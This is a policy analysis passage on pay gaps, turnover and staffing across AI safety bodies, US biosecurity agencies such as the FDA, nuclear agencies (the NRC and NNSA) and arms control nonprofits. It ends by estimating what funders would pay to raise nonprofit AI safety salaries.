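The EU pays less than the UK before tax, hires more slowly, and hires only EU citizens. Two of its employees moved to AISI in a single year, even though the difference in take-home pay may have been small. This suggests that money was not their only reason.

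### A US agency that raised its pay

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, used to pay its staff on the General Schedule, although its lawyers and accountants could earn far more at law firms and banks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that about 15 per cent of the SEC's lawyers, accountants and examiners left in 2000, more than twice the rate in comparable jobs across the government.

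In January 2002 a new law let the SEC leave the General Schedule and pay about as much as the federal banking regulators. The SEC introduced its new scale that May, and turnover across the agency stayed below 10 per cent in the following years.

Higher pay probably helped, but turnover among the same professions had already fallen to about 9 per cent in 2001, when the technology boom had ended and private employers were hiring fewer people. Comparing only 2000 with 2003 would overstate the effect of the raises, because most of the fall in turnover came before them.

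The SEC's raises were also designed to match pay at other regulators rather than on Wall Street. Matching other regulators costs much less than matching industry, and it could stop staff from leaving for a better-paying public agency. AI safety bodies have less to gain from matching other agencies because their best-paying rivals are AI companies. AISI could learn more from its own records by comparing how many technical staff leave each year, and for which employers, before and after it next raises the allowance.

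## Biosecurity: competition from biotechnology and AI companies

Drug companies hire scientists away from the US government, but there is much less evidence that this deprives biosecurity of experts. The best data cover people who review new drugs for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which drugs and vaccines companies may sell in the United States. In the largest study, about a fifth of the reviewers later joined drug companies. But most drug reviewers are not biosecurity specialists, and the study did not include people who plan for pandemics, screen DNA orders or work at nonprofits.

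The FDA is short of staff today mainly because the government laid people off and encouraged others to retire early in 2025, rather than because of industry pay. The agency lost more than 3,000 employees that year.

### Which experts companies want

Drug companies want virologists for their laboratory skills, but they also pay for knowledge of regulation. *The FDA Revolving Door*, a doctoral thesis by Yang (2023), cites estimates that each day's delay in approving a new drug costs its maker about $1 million on average. Someone who can prevent a few weeks' delay is therefore worth a very high salary.

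Analysts who specialise in pandemic planning or the treaty against biological weapons have less to offer drug companies. Some could move into government relations, but most would probably choose between nonprofits, universities and public agencies.

According to the Government Accountability Office's *FDA Workforce* (2022), the FDA reported in 2018 that salaries in 10 of its most important occupations were at least 20 per cent below the private-sector average. Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, has said that drug companies can pay FDA staff twice as much. The two claims are compatible because the first gives a minimum gap for whole occupations and the second describes what some individuals could get.

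A 20 per cent gap is much smaller than the gaps in AI and close to the 17 per cent that the biologists in Stern's study gave up to work for science-oriented employers. Many biologists might therefore accept an FDA salary if the job gave them similar freedom to do research and publish, though reviewing companies' applications probably offers less of that freedom.

| Employer and role | Pay per year | What the figure covers |
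|---|---|---|
| University postdoc | About $50,000 | Salary |
| US government, GS-15 specialist in Washington | $169,279–$197,200 | Base salary, 2026 |
| Vertex, median employee | Over $264,000 | Total compensation, 2025 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness researcher | $310,000–$460,000 | Base salary, January 2026 |

The figure for Vertex, a biotechnology company, comes from BioSpace's *FDA’s absent leaders, the millions pharma CEOs make, and pancreatic cancer’s momentum*. It was the highest median in BioSpace's comparison of drug companies, so a typical one pays less. It also covers all of Vertex's employees, from laboratory technicians to lawyers. A government scientist at the $197,200 cap who moved to a job paying the Vertex median would gain about a third, or less after allowing for the federal pension.

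These figures don't cover pay at DNA-synthesis companies or at the main biosecurity nonprofits. The nonprofits include SecureBio, which evaluates AI models for biological risks; IBBIS, which promotes safeguards for DNA synthesis; the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which also works on biological threats; and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university research centre. The size of the pay gap at these organisations is therefore still unknown, and FDA salaries are a poor guide to it.

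Unlike drug companies, AI companies hire biologists to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon and to design safeguards against this. The OpenAI job in the table was on the team that prepares for severe risks from the company's models, and was not specifically for a biologist. The top of its pay range was more than twice the federal cap, before any equity.

If AI companies pay biologists anything like that, they could compete more strongly than biotechnology firms for people who understand both pathogens and AI models. As with AI safety researchers, many of them would still work in biosecurity after moving.

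### Drug reviewers who joined industry

Yang followed 724 FDA reviewers who worked on 1,121 drug applications between 2009 and 2019. By the end of the period 381 were still at the agency. Another 202 had gone to nonprofits, universities or companies outside the drug industry, and 142 had joined drug companies that had applied for approval of new drugs. (These groups add up to 725, so there is a small error somewhere.)

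Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad used LinkedIn and other public records to study a smaller group, the reviewers of cancer and blood-disease drugs from 2001 to 2010. KFF Health News reported their results in *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. In 2018, the journal *Science* looked at 16 former FDA medical examiners who had worked on 28 drug approvals. Eleven were working for or advising companies they had recently regulated, according to BioSpace's *FDA Job Cuts, Key Departures Bring ‘Revolving Door’ Debate Front and Center*.

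| Study | Reviewers followed | Left the FDA | Went to industry | Share of all reviewers | Share of those who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | 724 | 344 | 142 | 20% | 41% |
| Bien and Prasad | 55 | 26 | 15 | 27% | 58% |
| *Science* | Leavers only | 16 | 11 | Not available | 69% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. In Bien and Prasad's study, more than half of the reviewers who left moved to industry, but they made up just over a quarter of all reviewers. BioSpace reported the larger figure as the share of all reviewers.

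Yang's study gives the best estimate because it is by far the largest. Its estimate may be low, because it counts only moves to companies that had submitted new drug applications, while the other two studies include consultants. Cancer reviewers may also get more offers than most, since companies develop so many cancer drugs.

The 142 people in Yang's study left over 11 years, or about 13 a year. Recent losses at the FDA also appear slow. In the year to September 2024, its drug centre lost 287 people, about 5 per cent of its staff. That figure includes retirements and moves to other parts of the government, so industry must have taken a smaller share. But losing a few experienced people can do considerable harm. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, found in 2012 that new scientific staff at the FDA took one to three years to get up to speed.

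None of this shows that pay caused the moves. Reviewers may also leave because they want to develop drugs, live somewhere else or escape a bad manager. Location seems to matter, and Yang used a reviewer's distance from a company as a measure of how attractive the company would be to them.

The prospect of an industry job may also help the FDA. Junior reviewers who later joined drug companies took longer over their reviews than those who did not, which Yang interprets as an effort to impress future employers. Drugs from companies that employed more experienced former reviewers had fewer reports of harmful effects after approval. Yang argues that a broad ban on reviewers moving to industry could keep useful knowledge from companies.

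The results for supervisors were more worrying, because drugs approved by those who later joined industry had more reports of harmful effects. This suggests that these supervisors had been more lenient. Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, told KFF Health News that so many people check each decision that one reviewer has limited influence. Even so, if higher pay made supervisors less interested in pleasing a future employer, it could be worth more to the public than the savings from having to replace fewer of them.

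The reported moves closest to biosecurity involve vaccines. BMJ Group's *Practice highlights “critical loophole” in the revolving door* reported that two FDA officials who had worked on covid-19 vaccine approvals left for the vaccine maker Moderna, and that every FDA commissioner since 2000 had gone on to work for industry. These cases show that companies want people with this experience, but they don't show how many other vaccine experts stayed.

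### Special pay for government health scientists

For years, US health agencies have been able to pay some staff outside the normal pay scale. *Enhancing EPA Science Capability for a Complex Future* (National Academies, 2024) explains that Title 42 of the US Code lets them appoint scientists and consultants outside ordinary civil service rules. These agencies include the FDA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), all part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

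GAO's *Human Capital* (2012) reports that the department increased its Title 42 posts from 5,361 in 2006 to 6,697 in 2010, when 1,461 of the people in them earned more than the normal federal cap of $155,500. That is only about 22 per cent, so the department was probably using Title 42 as much to hire quickly as to pay above the cap. At the NIH, 44 per cent of researchers and clinical practitioners had Title 42 appointments.

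GAO examined how the department used these powers and whether it followed its own rules, but not whether the powers reduced vacancies. The department's policy allowed one type of Title 42 appointment only after other hiring methods had failed to produce a qualified candidate. GAO found few records showing that the department had tried those methods first. The personnel data were also unreliable, which would have made it hard to measure the effect of higher pay. The department later improved its records and guidance.

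Title 42 appointments can also be less secure than ordinary government jobs. The terms last up to five years. The CDC and NIH used to renew them routinely, but union representatives said the agencies had stopped doing so, according to PBS's *Skilled scientists at these government agencies are quietly being let go*. Scientists who can't count on renewal may want more money to take the job, which would offset part of the benefit of a higher salary.

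The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 also lets the FDA appoint qualified medical product staff directly and set up a separate pay system for them. The FDA has used these powers to recruit and keep scientists, doctors and regulatory lawyers, for whom the pay gap with industry is especially large.

GAO found that by 2022 the FDA still had no performance measures to show whether the higher pay was working, and nobody could say how many vacancies it had filled or how many resignations it had prevented. The FDA also had no agency-wide staffing plan. Its last one had covered 2010 to 2012, and the officials in charge did not know it existed. The individual centres did plan each year for the skills they needed.

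The new pay also created competition inside the agency. Government Executive (2022) reported that officials told GAO gaps were opening between centres that used the powers heavily and those that used them less or were ineligible. When one centre hires from another, the FDA as a whole gains no staff. The FDA had particular trouble with supervisors, because it could not pay enough extra to make managing people worthwhile.

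Congress had also authorised much higher pay for a smaller group, the department's Senior Biomedical Research Service, a category of senior scientists. The Cures Act allowed the service to grow from 500 to 2,000 members and raised its top pay to $400,000. Mezher (2020) reported in *GAO finds HHS not using new authority for hiring top scientists* that the department had not used these new powers by May 2020. The legal limit on pay was therefore not what stopped the department from offering these scientists more.

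The FDA was also slow to hire. In an assessment written after a 2017 law on its funding, it described persistent vacancies in its centres and a long hiring process that frustrated candidates and managers.

### What the federal cuts changed

The FDA's *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research & Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research Net Hiring Data* records how many people joined and left its two main review centres. The biologics centre is more relevant to biosecurity because it handles vaccines. Years in the data run from October to September.

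| Centre and year | Staff at start | Joined | Left | Left, as share of starting staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 2023 | 5,482 | 658 | 355 | 6% |
| Drugs, 2024 | 5,785 | 546 | 287 | 5% |
| Drugs, 2025 | 6,044 | 126 | 1,219 | 20% |
| Biologics, 2023 | 1,236 | 145 | 113 | 9% |
| Biologics, 2024 | 1,268 | 177 | 72 | 6% |
| Biologics, 2025 | 1,373 | 101 | 325 | 24% |

Both centres grew in 2023 and 2024, although drug companies paid more. In 2025 the drug centre lost more than four times as many people as in 2024. It also hired so few people that it would have shrunk even if departures had stayed at their 2024 level.

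The data don't show why people left or where they went. Some of those who left in 2025 may well have gone to industry. Genevieve Kanter, who studies public policy at the University of Southern California, told BioSpace that she expected more staff to move to industry because the government had fewer other jobs to offer them. In such cases the layoffs caused the move, even if the new job paid better.

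The low departure rate in 2024 is not clear evidence that the Cures Act's higher pay helped the FDA keep staff, either. Biotechnology companies had been cutting jobs since 2022, when investment in the industry fell, so they may have made fewer offers to FDA staff.

The FDA has since tried to rebuild. In June 2026 it was looking to hire about 2,200 people, including some who had recently left, and had secured about 600, according to BioSpace's *FDA hiring 2,200 people to staff up after last year’s DOGE cuts*. The acting head of the drug centre said departures had fallen back to their historical rate. But the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026). Nathan Downing, a lawyer who works with companies the FDA regulates, told Bilodeau the shortages were unlikely to end soon.

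The layoffs in government and industry should make it easier for biosecurity nonprofits to recruit, because an unemployed vaccine scientist has less reason to hold out for a biotechnology salary. But many of those laid off have skills that a small policy institute does not need, and nonprofits still have to fund any new post.

The government also has fewer places for biosecurity experts to work. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a March workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons and research laboratory. It reports that the government had stood down several national biosecurity institutions, including the White House's central coordinating function. Participants said White House interest in biosecurity had repeatedly surged and collapsed over nearly 30 years. An expert who has been through one of these cycles may prefer a company job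 even at equal pay, if it seems more secure.

### Many applicants but few candidates

Biosecurity jobs can attract hundreds of applicants. One engineering student considering the field found that every listing they saw on LinkedIn had at least 300 applicants per position, and that many were for senior roles. Yet some people who recruit for the field say its main constraint is a shortage of people. They estimate that only about 160 people work full time on preventing the most extreme biological risks, such as engineered pandemics.

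Applications greatly outnumber applicants. Suppose that biosecurity organisations fill 20 posts in a year and receive 300 applications for each. That makes 6,000 applications, but only 300 people if everyone applies for every post. It is also hard to tell from LinkedIn's figures how many applicants are qualified.

The recruiters mostly want people who can start organisations, lead teams and manage practical projects such as stockpiling protective equipment. The typical applicant does not fit this description, and someone who could found an organisation will not apply for a junior engineering job. The field can therefore turn away many capable graduates and still lack people to create the jobs those graduates want.

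Raising junior salaries would probably attract more applicants without solving either problem. Funders could help graduates more by paying for additional posts. As in AI safety, higher pay is more likely to make a difference for experienced managers. Many of these managers do not need a background in biology, so a biosecurity nonprofit may have to compete for them with logistics and technology companies rather than with drug makers.

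### Adding biotechnology expertise to government

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Equip the U.S. Government with Necessary Biotechnology Resources and Expertise* proposes several ways to give the US government more expertise, most of which do not involve higher pay. It recommends that the Office of Personnel Management train federal staff in biotechnology and assess which posts agencies will need over the next five and ten years. It also recommends that the office tell agencies which special hiring powers they already have. That would be a cheap first step, given that the health department left its power to pay senior scientists $400,000 unused for years.

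Some of the commission's proposals would make better use of existing experts. It found that some biotechnology specialists at the health and agriculture departments lack the security clearances to see information highly relevant to their work. Experts who leave the government may also lose their clearances, which take time and money to grant. The commission suggests keeping a group of cleared outside experts, including former employees, who could advise on national security.

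This would reduce the harm when a government virologist joins a biotechnology company, because the government could still ask the virologist for advice. Staff exchanges between agencies and companies, which the commission also supports, could have a similar benefit. But an adviser whose employer sells vaccines has a financial interest in what the government decides to buy, so neither arrangement can fully replace independent staff.

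The commission recommends stronger powers over pay for the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress on policy. It also wants the Government Accountability Office to hire at least 50 more scientists and engineers to assess new technologies. Even if all 50 earned the federal maximum of $197,200, their salaries would total less than $10 million a year.

The commission is also concerned about competition from abroad. *Build the Biotechnology Workforce of the Future* reports that Chinese institutions have offered leading US scientists their own buildings and departments, and made very generous offers to postdocs to start laboratories. For a postdoc, the chance to run a laboratory may matter more than the salary, and a US agency could not match it by raising pay alone.

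Buchanan and colleagues reported that, by March 2026, the government had carried out few of the commission's recommendations, despite interest from both political parties. They also found that almost nobody had a job linking the public and private sectors, although the United States increasingly relies on partnerships between the two for its biological defences. People in those jobs would need to understand both government and industry, so they are likely to have well-paid alternatives.

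## Nuclear policy: regulators, weapons laboratories and arms control groups

The two main US nuclear agencies have shrunk since 2024, but better pay in industry probably caused only part of the loss. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has lost about a sixth of its staff, and many of those who left have skills that reactor companies want. The agency that maintains US nuclear weapons has lost about 12 per cent of its federal staff, mainly because it almost stopped hiring in 2025 while the government paid people to leave. Few companies compete with arms control groups for staff, so these groups probably find it harder to fund posts than to fill them.

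### Why reactor companies want NRC staff

NRC staff who review reactor designs know what evidence will satisfy the agency, which makes them valuable to companies developing new reactors. Utilities need similar knowledge when they renew or change their licences. The NRC expects many more applications for advanced reactors, which will add to its workload while giving more companies a reason to recruit its staff.

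GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, reports that NRC officials and most of the outside experts GAO interviewed thought competition from industry had recently affected the NRC's workforce more than before. These opinions do not show how many people left for industry or how much more they earned there.

The NRC shrank from 2,957 employees in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. About 740 people left and 270 joined, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), a commentary that uses GAO's figures to defend the agency's recent changes. Nine in ten of those who left retired or resigned, and the NRC dismissed four people.

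A specialist who retires from government may be moving to a job in industry. Under the main federal pension scheme, a 62-year-old with 30 years' service can retire on about a third of their recent average salary, or roughly $65,000 a year for someone at the $197,200 salary cap. If they then take a company job at the same salary, their income rises by a third, but published salary tables would show no gap. About a third of NRC employees can already retire, twice the share in the government as a whole, so this could affect hundreds of people.

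However, the NRC used to retain staff fairly well on much the same pay scale. In a December 2024 audit of recruitment and retention, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2024) concluded that the agency was "effective at retaining staff to address critical skills shortfalls", as FEDweek reported, and credited flexible schedules and the way the agency advances salaries. The share of staff leaving then rose from 7.6 per cent in the 2024 fiscal year to 12.4 per cent in 2025. Federal pay hardly changed, so the rise must have come from a change in what companies offered or in what it was like to work at the NRC.

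### Politics and the hiring freeze

In 2025, President Trump fired a Democratic commissioner of the NRC, and the commission took on a staff member from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body. Nearly a dozen NRC experts and industry officials told Axios (2025) they feared that the public would come to see the agency as guided by politics rather than safety expertise. Doubts about its independence could drive staff away even without a better offer, as at the US centre for AI safety.

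Some of the problems at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were older. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a June 2025 meeting where former commissioners, managers and staff discussed the agency's culture. One of the four sessions covered recruitment and retention, another covered accountability between managers and staff, and a third covered how the agency handles professional disagreements.

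The hiring freeze probably did more to shrink the agency than the rise in departures. At the 2024 departure rate, the NRC would have lost roughly 220 people in fiscal 2025 instead of about 350, and would still have needed to hire more than 200 a year to stay the same size. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and added 59 (about 44 a year), according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). By then hiring had begun to recover, and Freedom Bunker reported that recruits outnumbered leavers again that spring.

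Crowell said that the NRC's most experienced people had left and that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. If he is right, the NRC would still be short of people who can lead a review even if it returned to its old headcount. Reactor developers would also pay the most for experienced reviewers.

### What the ADVANCE Act added

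The ADVANCE Act of July 2024, a law meant to speed up the licensing of new reactors, gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) three ways to compete for staff. It can appoint people directly, pay them more flexibly, and give bonuses for joining or for good performance. The Government Accountability Office found that the agency used only the bonuses in the first two years. The NRC paid 18 people a total of $335,000, an average of about $18,600.

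For someone at the federal pay cap, a bonus of that size would match less than half of a 20 per cent raise from a rival employer, and only for a year. Eighteen people are also well under 1 per cent of the staff. The Act's pay powers have therefore had no real test, so the NRC's losses since 2024 are not evidence that those powers fail.

The NRC told GAO that it had delayed partly because it had just reorganised and wanted to work out which skills it lacked before deciding whom to pay more. The planning tool for this is late, and the NRC now expects to finish it by the end of 2026. The agency also had no measures of whether the new powers help it hire or keep people, a weakness GAO had also found in the FDA's higher pay. According to GAO, the NRC had still not evaluated its older recruitment and retention incentives for hard-to-fill posts by June 2026.

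Direct appointments may help more than higher pay. The inspector general found that the NRC's eight-step hiring process took 148 days on average and risked losing applicants to other offers. But the NRC was already exempt from many of the usual civil service hiring rules at the time, so another legal exemption will not help much if its own procedures cause the delays.

The administration's budget proposal for 2027 would also cut 196 full-time posts at the NRC, or 7 per cent. This implies that the NRC had funding for about 2,800 posts in 2026 and would have about 2,600 after the cut, still slightly more than the 2,477 people it employed in June. The comparison is rough, because the percentage is rounded and a post is not always one person, but it suggests that the NRC has had money for more people than it has managed to hire or keep.

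The NRC's staffing needs are unclear. Officials told GAO that more efficient methods could reduce them by about 300 full-time posts, according to Freedom Bunker. It also reports that the NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, four months ahead of schedule. Crowell warned senators that the agency was meeting such targets while reviewing applications largely one at a time. He doubted that it could meet them with several applications at once, and worried that it lacked the skills to review some advanced designs, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*.

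The NRC has prepared for a reactor boom before. After a 2005 law offered tax incentives for nuclear power, the agency hired many more people for work that "ultimately did not occur", according to a 2017 GAO report. An advantage of bonuses is that the NRC can stop paying them if the applications don't arrive.

### Weapons staff and the contractors they oversee

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, maintains US nuclear weapons and works to secure nuclear materials and prevent proliferation. Contractors do most of the work, with about 70,000 employees at sites such as the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories. Fewer than 2,000 federal employees oversee them.

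Federal employees are subject to government pay limits. The contractors set salaries themselves, but the government covers their costs and the NNSA must approve significant changes to pay and benefits. A federal engineer who oversees a laboratory may therefore work every day with people whose employer could pay more than the government can.

The laboratories also have pay problems. GAO found that contractor staff left at unusually high rates in fiscal 2021 and 2022, partly because the NNSA was slow to approve the changes contractors needed to stay competitive, according to Government Executive (2024). The NNSA aims to decide within 60 days. Faster approvals would help the laboratories respond to rival offers even if the total salary budget stayed the same. But GAO reported in July 2026 that the NNSA had not completed its analysis of the scientific and technical staff it needs, so the agency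 may not know where raises would help most.

The NNSA also had trouble keeping federal staff before 2025. In May 2024 GAO attributed this partly to competition from other agencies and private employers. Officials in the non-proliferation office instead blamed the loss of scientists and other technical staff on an "overwhelming workload caused by not having enough staff", according to FEDmanager's *NNSA Must Budget for More Staff*. Additional posts could fix that problem without raising salaries.

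### Buyouts, dismissals and ordinary departures

The NNSA's federal workforce grew to a peak of 1,991 at the end of 2024, then fell to 1,755 by early 2026. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026, attributes the drop mainly to the agency hiring very few people and many employees choosing to retire or resign.

In 2025 the government's deferred resignation programme let federal employees stop working but be paid for several more months before leaving. Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), a blog post based on the full GAO report, gives the number of NNSA employees who took the offer. The table uses the post's figures for January to December 2025.

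| How people left the NNSA in 2025 | Number | Share of the 1,991 staff at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Retired through the programme | 84 | 4.2% |
| Resigned through the programme | 28 | 1.4% |
| Left in other ways | 144 | 7.2% |
| Total | 256 | 12.9% |

The 144 people in the third row include ordinary retirees, and some of the rest presumably left for family reasons or other government jobs. Even if all of them had left for better-paid jobs in industry, the NNSA would have lost only 7.2 per cent of its workforce that way, slightly below the share of NRC staff who left in 2024. The NNSA could have replaced them all at its earlier pace of hiring, but it recruited only 35 people in the whole of 2025, compared with 95 in its best quarter of 2024.

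Some people who took the buyout may also have had industry offers. Moynihan, in *Trauma, Not Dignity*, points out that such programmes appeal most to people who are confident of finding another job. An engineer earning $160,000 who gets six months' paid leave receives $80,000 for leaving, on top of any gain in salary at the next job. The programme therefore added to the existing incentive to leave for better pay. Moynihan also argues that many of the government's "voluntary" resignations in 2025 were coerced, so not everyone who resigned necessarily preferred another job.

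Dismissals had little lasting effect on staff numbers. Early in 2025 the Energy Department dismissed a large group of NNSA staff, then tried to get them back. Sputnik's *US Energy Secretary Admits to Have Mistakenly Fired Several Critical Nuclear Workers* (2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a Senate committee that the dismissals were his mistake and that all but two of the staff had returned. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but GAO's figures are consistent with his account. Bureaucracy Times reported that only 45 of the 669 people who left between fiscal 2023 and early 2026 did so involuntarily.

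The dismissals may still have persuaded others to leave, and the government shutdown that October may have done the same. The NNSA sent about 1,400 employees home during the shutdown and kept 375 at work, according to The New Republic's *Trump Furloughs Top Nuclear Weapons Staff*. Job security used to be one of the advantages that made up for lower federal pay.

Comparing the NNSA with the rest of the government also suggests that industry pay was not the main cause. By Moynihan's count, the federal workforce shrank by about 12.1 per cent between January 2025 and August 2026, almost exactly as much as the NNSA, although most federal employees have no nuclear skills. If hiring by weapons contractors and reactor companies had been the main reason for the NNSA's losses, the agency should have shrunk more than average, unless the exemption of national security jobs from the hiring freeze protected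 it. The NNSA recruited only 35 people in a year, so the exemption cannot have helped much.

Staff numbers in the occupations the NNSA considers critical to its mission, such as nuclear engineering, fell by 13.6 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent in other occupations. Industry demand may explain some of that difference. But the critical occupations also include contract specialists, and the agency's management and budget office lost nearly 22 per cent of its staff.

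The NNSA did not lack money for salaries, either. The account that pays the agency's federal staff rose from $475 million to $525 million while the workforce shrank, Bureaucracy Times reports. The administration has requested $577.1 million for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*.

NNSA officials told GAO that the cuts had led them to reduce some oversight, including of how contractors protect nuclear materials. One field office lost about 40 percent of the staff who oversee this protection. An agency study had put the ideal federal workforce at 2,369 full-time posts by 2026, about 600 more than the number of federal employees NNSA has.

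### Who else would hire an arms control analyst

Most arms control analysts work for governments, universities or nonprofits such as the Arms Control Association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. No company earns much by selling treaty analysis, so these employers mostly compete with each other for analysts. A government post may well be an analyst's best-paid option.

Some people in nuclear policy have commercially valuable skills. Companies that export reactors need staff who understand export licences and the international inspections that check whether nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. Weapons laboratories and defence contractors hire physicists and engineers who can assess missiles or detect hidden tests. Nonprofits have to compete with these employers for such people, even if they can easily hire historians of arms control.

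Public records give only a partial view of what arms control groups pay. Form 990 lists a charity's leaders and up to five other employees who earned more than $100,000, so a junior analyst on $80,000 does not appear. But if a charity lists only two such employees, everyone else below the leadership earned $100,000 or less. Job advertisements are better evidence for junior salaries, but small groups advertise few posts, and a single advert may not be typical. Large institutes such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative are also a poor guide to pay at a group with a dozen staff.

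A salary gap matters for hiring only if people in the lower-paid job could get the higher-paid one, so even an accurate salary comparison would not by itself show that pay is the obstacle. For example, a reactor engineer may earn twice as much as an analyst on $90,000, but this does not make the analyst harder to hire if the analyst could not get the engineer's job.

### The MacArthur Foundation's exit

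Arms control groups depend heavily on a few foundations. The MacArthur Foundation, for years the field's largest private funder, announced in 2021 that it would stop funding nuclear work, and it made final grants to help grantees adjust. It made this decision after reviewing its own strategy, not because of what analysts could earn in industry. The case therefore helps distinguish a shortage of funded posts from a shortage of willing people.

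As an invented example, a field whose funders provide $30 million a year for staff can employ 200 people at $150,000 each. If a funder that gives $10 million leaves, the field can afford only 133, and the other 67 have to find other work. The remaining employers then have a larger pool of experienced candidates. If they responded to the loss of talent by raising pay 20 per cent, they could afford only 111 people. Higher salaries could therefore worsen a shortage caused by lost funding.

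If lost grants are the better explanation, the tax returns of former MacArthur grantees should show smaller staffs after about 2023 and little change in pay per person. Their remaining vacancies should attract plenty of qualified applicants. If pay is the better explanation, the same groups should have kept their posts, struggled to fill them and raised salaries to compete.

The exit alone cannot settle the question, because the final grants spread the loss over several years and other foundations may have replaced part of the money. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also increased interest in nuclear risks, which could have attracted both donors and applicants. A field that has just lost its largest funder may also put off able graduates for years, because they see no secure career in it. This would look like a shortage of talent even though it was caused by a lack of money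 for posts.

### How the three labour markets compare

| Labour market | Who else wants the skills | Most likely main obstacle | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC reactor specialists | Reactor developers and utilities | Industry pay for experienced staff, together with slow hiring and the 2025 freeze | Moderate on hiring, weak on pay |
| NNSA federal staff | Weapons contractors, other agencies | Too few recruits, together with buyouts | Fairly strong |
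| Arms control analysts | Few companies, except for technical specialists | Too few funded posts | Weak, mostly inferred from who hires them |

Pay gaps seem to matter most where companies can use the same skills. This would explain why NRC officials complain about competition from industry, while a treaty analyst is more likely to worry about the next grant. But competition from companies does not always make pay the main problem. The NNSA faces such competition, yet its staffing fell mostly because it stopped replacing people who left.

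The NRC could test this explanation with its own records. If industry pay is driving people out, reactor engineers should resign more often than the agency's accountants and human resources staff, who lived through the same politics and buyouts. If both groups leave at the same rate, demand from reactor companies is probably not the reason. The NRC could also use its new pay powers for some hard-to-fill posts and see whether they fill faster than similar posts at the old salaries. If they don't, raising pay would be a waste of money.

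For arms control, the explanation would be wrong if groups with money to hire left posts open for months because their preferred candidates took better-paid jobs elsewhere. It would also be wrong if a large new grant mainly raised existing analysts' salaries and added few new analysts. Evidence from temporary fellowships would be weaker, since graduates may accept low pay for a year but refuse it in a permanent job.

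## What it costs funders to raise nonprofit pay

Paying 200 nonprofit safety researchers as much as a mid-level OpenAI researcher earns would cost funders roughly $120 million to $160 million more a year. Halving the gap in total compensation would cost half as much, and matching only base salaries would cost far less. Funders could probably find the money, because Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to give away shares worth many times these amounts. It is less certain that higher pay would add many researchers. Some of the new donors also work for companies that the nonprofits assess.

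### What one nonprofit employee costs

Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI wanted $13 million to employ 14 people for two years. That is about $464,000 per person per year, but it has to cover all of AVERI's costs, so the average salary must be a good deal lower. If the average salary were $300,000, AVERI would have about $164,000 per person left each year for benefits, payroll taxes, offices, travel and computing.

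By January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million, enough for about eight people at that rate. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage named six colleagues and said AVERI could hire more people with more donations. So money seems to have limited AVERI's growth, at least at first, whereas METR has struggled to find enough people it wants to hire.

### Three ways to raise pay for 200 researchers

The extra cost depends on what the researchers earn now. The table uses three current salaries: $200,000 for a nonprofit that pays much less than METR, $300,000 for one like AVERI, and $394,000, the middle of METR's range. The first two are assumptions. As in the earlier comparison, OpenAI's base salary is $370,000 and its total compensation is about $1 million.

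| Salary now | Extra cost per year of matching OpenAI's base salary | Halving the gap in total compensation | Closing the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $34 million | $80 million | $160 million |
| $300,000 | $14 million | $70 million | $140 million |
| $394,000 | None | $61 million | $121 million |

The table shows only the cost of the raises, because rent and travel cost the same whatever the researchers earn. With all costs included, employing 200 people at a nonprofit like AVERI costs about $93 million a year. The total would rise to $107 million if the nonprofit matched OpenAI's base salary, $163 million if it halved the pay gap with OpenAI, and $233 million if it closed the gap completely.

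Matching base salaries has already become more expensive. The midpoint of the higher salary range OpenAI advertised for one safety job in October 2026 is $440,000. Matching that would cost $9 million a year for researchers on METR's pay, $28 million for those earning $300,000 and $48 million for those earning $200,000.

The $1 million estimate of total compensation is rough, but it fits what another company has reportedly offered. In 2025 Microsoft offered top engineers salaries above $400,000 and stock worth nearly $2 million, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If the engineers earned the stock over four years, as is common, salary and stock together come to about $900,000 a year.

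Funders cannot know what closing the gap will cost, because it depends on the price of company shares. For researchers who now earn $300,000, the cost would fall from $140 million to $77 million a year if OpenAI's shares lost half their value. If the shares rose to 3.2 times their current value, as Anthropic's did between April and November 2026, the cost would rise to about $418 million a year. A funder that promised to keep up with AI companies' pay would take on a risk that the companies' shareholders normally bear.

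A nonprofit might not need to offer the full $1 million, since it would pay in cash, which some people prefer to shares that may lose value. If researchers valued OpenAI's equity at 70 per cent of its estimated worth, a cash salary of $811,000 would match OpenAI's package, and raising pay from $300,000 to match it would cost $102 million instead of $140 million. But other researchers want shares because they expect the price to rise, and no realistic salary would satisfy them.

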